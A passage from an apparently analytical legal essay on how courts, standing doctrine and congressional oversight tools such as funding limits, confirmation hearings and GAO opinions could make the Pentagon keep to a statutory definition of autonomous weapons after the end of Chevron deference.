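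**An injured person** could show harm most easily but may be the least likely to win. The law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims that arise in foreign countries or from combat in wartime. Two journalists who believed they were on an American kill list sued under the Administrative Procedure Act instead. In 2018 a judge let one of them continue, partly because officials had made the alleged decision to target him far from any battlefield. A judge later dismissed the case after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, and in 2021 an appeals court held that he had not plausibly alleged that the United States had targeted him. Someone hurt by a missile would also have to show that the way the Pentagon classified the weapon had caused the injury.

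**A campaign group** would normally have no standing to sue, but Congress could change that by requiring the Pentagon to publish the weapons report. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters challenged the commission's decision that a pro-Israel lobbying group was not a "political committee" and so did not have to disclose its finances. The Supreme Court held that being denied information the law required to be public was a sufficient injury for standing. The election law also let people with a grievance sue. Requiring a public weapons report and creating a similar right to sue would be the most direct way to have a judge review the omission of a missile from the report.

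### Does the end of deference matter here?

The argument that it weakens the Pentagon's control is based on statutes. When a statute leaves a term undefined, the Pentagon can no longer count on giving the term any reasonable meaning and changing that meaning later. Huang (2026) goes further and argues that judges should act as "co-equal arbiters" in national security cases.

*Japan Whaling* shows that the old rule could matter. Congress had required the Secretary of Commerce to certify countries whose fishing undermined an international conservation program, and certification triggered sanctions. Japan exceeded its whaling quotas, but the Secretary agreed not to certify it in return for a promise to stop. Like the Pentagon in the missile example, he had decided that something fell outside a category Congress wanted him to report. The Supreme Court upheld his decision 5–4, partly because his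 reading of the statute was reasonable. A court that had to find the best reading might have ruled the other way.

The opposite claim, that the ruling changes almost nothing here, also has good support. Just Security's *Foreign Affairs Deference After Chevron*, published on the day of the decision, predicted "ripples" rather than "waves" for national security cases, because courts had often deferred to the executive in such cases for reasons other than *Chevron*.

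Donohue adds that few national security cases depended on the old rule. Most concern whether an agency followed the right procedure or had enough evidence, and the old rule never applied to an agency's reading of the Administrative Procedure Act. She finds that courts have become less willing to defer in these cases, so she expects the Act to matter more over time.

The second claim is right about current law. No statute defines an autonomous weapon for senior review, and hardly anyone could sue over one. The first claim would be right if Congress used the term in a statute, left it undefined and attached a consequence that gave someone standing to sue. If Congress instead wrote "as defined by the Secretary", the Pentagon would have about as much control over the definition as it had before 2024.

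The ruling could also have some effect without a lawsuit. If Congress passed such a law, the Pentagon's lawyers would have to advise on how a court would probably interpret the term. Before 2024, they could have simply asked whether the department's preferred reading was defensible. But nobody outside the department would see their advice, and a lawyer who thought a lawsuit unlikely might not worry much about how a court would interpret the term.

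### Enforcement without courts

Congress can enforce a definition itself, and the judges in *Hodel* gave this as a reason for not intervening. The three officials who review a weapon at each stage all need Senate confirmation, so senators can ask nominees how they would classify a particular missile. Committees can also hold classified hearings, where members can see evidence that a plaintiff would struggle to get.

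Congress's control of the Pentagon's money is the stronger tool. In the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026, Congress withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the Secretary's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on boats in Latin American waters. It could also withhold money until the Pentagon delivers an overdue report on autonomous weapons.

Congress could also refuse to fund the fielding of any weapon that meets a statutory definition until the senior officials have approved it. The Government Accountability Office, which gives Congress legal opinions on federal spending, could then say whether the Pentagon had spent money fielding a covered missile without that approval. Its opinions don't bind the executive branch, but members of Congress regularly request them, and nobody needs standing to do so.

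These tools depend on Congress being willing to use them. A majority that trusts the Secretary may never ask why a missile is missing from a report, and a minority usually can't withhold money on its own. A funding limit also normally expires with the annual act that contains it, so Congress would have to keep renewing it.
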